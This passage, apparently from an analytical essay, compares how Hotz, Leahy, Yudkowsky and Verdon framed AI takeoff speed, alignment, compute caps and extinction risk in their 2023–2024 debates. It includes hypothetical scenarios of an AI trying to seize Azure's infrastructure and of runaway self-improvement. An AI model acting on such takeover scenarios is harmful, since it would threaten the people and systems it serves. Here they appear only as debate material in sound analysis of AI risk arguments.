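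where d is the doubling time. A one-year head start produces a hundredfold advantage if AI ability doubles every 55 days. If it doubles every two years, the leader has to be more than 13 years ahead. Hotz could therefore accept superintelligence calmly as long as it arrived slowly, because competitors would be close behind.

Against Yudkowsky, Hotz said instead that time would let people shut AI down or solve alignment. The hope of solving alignment fits badly with his other statements. He had told Leahy that he fundamentally didn't believe in AI alignment, and according to the timestamped notes, he told Yudkowsky that people probably live in a universe where nobody can solve it. If so, more time wouldn't help anyone solve it.

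Hotz may have been using "alignment" in more than one sense. He told Leahy that an AI is aligned with the person who owns the computer and runs the software, and that whether a smarter AI can trick that AI is a separate question. Alignment in that sense is already easy, but Hotz thought alignment in Yudkowsky's sense was probably impossible. Either way, it's hard to see what alignment researchers would do with the extra time from a slow takeoff, so the balance of power was the more consistent reason for him to care about speed.

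His account of how the balance would hold also has a weakness. He told Leahy that an AI trying to seize Azure would fail if Azure had its own powerful AI to prove mathematically that its security was sound. But in the blog post, Hotz wrote that AIs will still write bugs, because a programmer who writes none is working too slowly and will lose to competitors. If competition forces defenders to leave bugs in, as Hotz expected, a slightly better attacker could find one, though companies might make an exception for their most important security software.

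### Limits and warning signs

Hotz was more willing to discuss restrictions with Leahy than his later argument with Yudkowsky might suggest. Leahy wanted a temporary cap on computing power. Hotz agreed that AI could become dangerous at some point, but thought Leahy's cap was far too low. He preferred to limit any one organisation to less than half of the world's computing power, perhaps 20 per cent.

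Hotz's cap of 20 per cent on any developer's share of the world's computing power would keep one developer from outgrowing all the others, which was what he wanted. It wouldn't slow AI down, because the amount allowed would grow with the total. Leahy objected that with the right software, more than a hundred organisations already had enough computing power to "break the world". If he was right, less than 1 per cent of the world's total would be enough, and Hotz's cap would allow someone to hold more than twenty times that.

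Hotz also named two signs that would worry him. One was a training run that could use as much computation in a day as people had used in all of human history. Humans have probably lived three or four trillion years in total, so by Hotz's figures computing power would have to double about 34 times from 2023. That would take about 130 years at his four-year doubling time, or about 25 years at 2.5-fold annual growth.

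The other sign was a system as good as GPT-4 that had learned through its own practice, as DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero did, instead of from human writing. Leahy was also worried about combining the two methods. Companies have since made heavy use of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trying things and receiving rewards, to improve models that first learned from human text. These models are closer to what Hotz and Leahy had in mind than GPT-4 was, but they don't clearly meet Hotz's condition because they still begin with human writing.

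Hotz had told Fridman in June that predicting text would never produce general intelligence, which would probably require reinforcement learning in elaborate environments. So he expected the change in method, but his August forecast considered only computing power and didn't allow for a new method that might make each chip more useful.

### Hotz in 2026

By March 2026 Hotz was betting money on rapid growth in the use of AI. His company, Tiny Corp, was raising $20 million at a valuation of $200 million, according to TBPN Digest's *Recursive self-improvement is the new AGI* (2026). He planned to buy a building in Oregon for $11.5 million and 3,000 graphics cards at about $2,500 each. Together these would use about $19 million of the $20 million. The company would run AI models there and sell tokens, the small pieces of text they produce. He hoped that cheap consumer hardware and electricity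 at three cents a kilowatt-hour would keep larger rivals from undercutting him.

Hotz was raising the money on the stated assumption that demand for tokens was about to soar, but he rejected the idea that AGI, or AI of general human ability, is a distinct threshold. He had taken this view before, telling Fridman in 2023 that he didn't much like the term "AGI" and telling Leahy that intelligence lies on a gradient with no sudden step.

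His expectation about demand is harder to reconcile with his August 2023 blog post, where he estimated that the world's computing power would double only every four years. If people will soon want far more AI than they use now, companies will probably buy chips much faster than that. Better software could meet some of the demand by producing more tokens from each chip, but his estimate left out that kind of growth. He may well have changed his mind about how fast AI will spread through the economy.

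He could expect all this and still reject foom, since customers can buy ten times as many tokens without any AI designing a better AI. His investment suggests he is confident that AI is useful, but it doesn't show whether he now thinks runaway self-improvement is possible.

### Leahy

Most of the arguments Leahy used against Verdon in February 2024 were ones he had already tried on Hotz. He had asked Hotz to imagine a weapon, built in a kitchen out of pliers and duct tape, that would collapse the false vacuum and kill everyone instantly. Hotz said that if such a weapon were possible, everyone would die whatever they did. Leahy thought Hotz was giving up too early. Even if attack is much easier than defence, he said, there may be worlds in which people coordinate well enough that nobody builds the weapon, and those are the worlds worth planning for.

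Leahy had also told Hotz that humanity was on a timer. If people kept developing technology without learning to work together better, they would eventually unlock a doomsday device and somebody would set it off. AI would make that happen sooner. He later made nearly the same argument to Verdon, about rolling dice, so losing confidence in arguments about AI was not his reason for adopting it.

He told Hotz about his views on takeoff because Hotz asked. Verdon doesn't seem to have asked, and Leahy was trying to find out what Verdon valued. The two debates therefore differ in emphasis, and much of that difference is due to the opponents.

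Speed may matter more to Leahy's conclusion than to Yudkowsky's. Leahy told Hotz that alignment was very hard, but that Hotz and a group of other smart people could probably solve it if they worked on it for ten years. MIRI thinks the work could take several generations. If AI ability doubled every year, a thousandfold gap would take about ten years to open, which is as long as Leahy's group would need. If it doubled every six months, they would have only about five years. Leahy also asked for a pause of a few years so that people could better understand what they were dealing with, which makes sense only if a few years would help.

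In 2024 Leahy and several colleagues published *The Compendium*, which argues that the race to build AI with general human ability is leading to human extinction. Such an AI could do AI research as well as people can, so self-improvement has an obvious place in the argument, as it did in his example of the thousand von Neumanns. Leahy had returned from technology in general to AI, but he had warned about AI throughout, and the shift doesn't suggest that he had come to think a hard takeoff more likely than he had told Hotz.

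### Verdon

In a long commentary, a writer much closer to Leahy's side accuses Verdon of changing his claims during the debate itself. The writer says Verdon would make a very reasonable claim and then a far stronger one minutes later, often going back and forth several times. By this account, he would also ask for a lot and soon afterwards say that his movement wanted only something modest. Philosophers call this a motte-and-bailey. Verdon and Leahy accused each other of something similar, which they called "bait and switch".

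The charge is plausible regarding growth. Verdon presented growth as good in itself, but also admitted he valued other things for their own sake. The commentary's writer thought the reasonable version of Verdon had a model of the world remarkably like Leahy's, and would have been happy to work with him.

Leahy's way of asking questions may have caused some of the shifting. *My thoughts on the Beff Jezos Connor Leahy debate* called the debate "insufferable" an hour in. The viewer, who felt somewhat closer to e/acc in practice, thought AI could become an existential threat but was nowhere near that point. Someone whose opponent keeps taking his words to their extreme will probably qualify them, which can look like a retreat.

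In December 2023, Verdon told Fridman that he didn't know if he believed in a fast takeoff. In February, he told Leahy that it was far too early to act on the dangers of AI. The second is a different claim and needs much more confidence, because someone who is merely unsure about a fast takeoff should want at least some preparation in case it happens.

Machine Learning Street Talk also recorded interviews on the day of the debate, including a joint one with Verdon and Leahy. The description of the episode, *Connor Leahy*, lists topics such as competent institutions, equal access to opportunity, the gap between people with and without AI, and the idea that the first AGI will be a messy mixture of components. Takeoff isn't on the list, though it could have come up in passing. The hosts added that they considered both e/acc and the fear of extinction from AI agents "quite extreme".

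According to the commentary, both men said the debate was good. Afterwards, on X, Verdon accused Leahy of grandstanding and invited Yudkowsky to debate him. He also promoted the claim that Leahy had called for violence, based on a remark Leahy made while explaining that society has to limit competition. During the debate, Verdon pointed out that the remark was a mistake but didn't seem seriously concerned. The commentary rejects the claim that Leahy called for violence, rightly given the context.

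Verdon gave a much harsher account of that remark when writing for his followers. That supports the charge that he adjusted his claims to his audience, but it isn't evidence that he changed his mind about foom. Since he had expressed only a doubt, a change of mind would be hard to show without a fairly direct later statement.

### The four compared

| | Earlier framing | Framing in the debate | Later framing | Does the evidence show a change? |
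|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Yudkowsky** | Rapid self-improvement was the central question in 2008 and 2013. By 2021 he expected a sudden end that growth figures might not foretell. | A large enough capability gap is fatal however long it takes to open. He still expected foom but said it wasn't a crux. | In 2025 he denied that his book needed a fast takeoff. | Yes, in emphasis and wording, mostly before 2023. No sign of a change in belief. |
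| **Hotz** | People will use AI against each other, and a sudden lead would upset the balance of power. | There will be no foom, so people will have time to respond. | In 2026 he still rejected AGI as a threshold but expected demand for AI to soar. | Yes, in emphasis. He may also expect faster growth than he did in 2023, but there is no clear change on foom. |
| **Leahy** | A hard takeoff is unlikely, but he can't rule it out. | People who keep developing powerful technology without a plan will eventually destroy themselves. | In 2024 he argued that the race to build human-level AI leads to extinction. | Only in emphasis, which depended partly on his opponent. |
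| **Verdon** | He doubted a fast takeoff and expected "one big exponential". | It is far too early to act on the dangers of AI. | After the debate he attacked Leahy's conduct on X. | Yes, in tone. The evidence is too thin to show whether his view of takeoff changed. |
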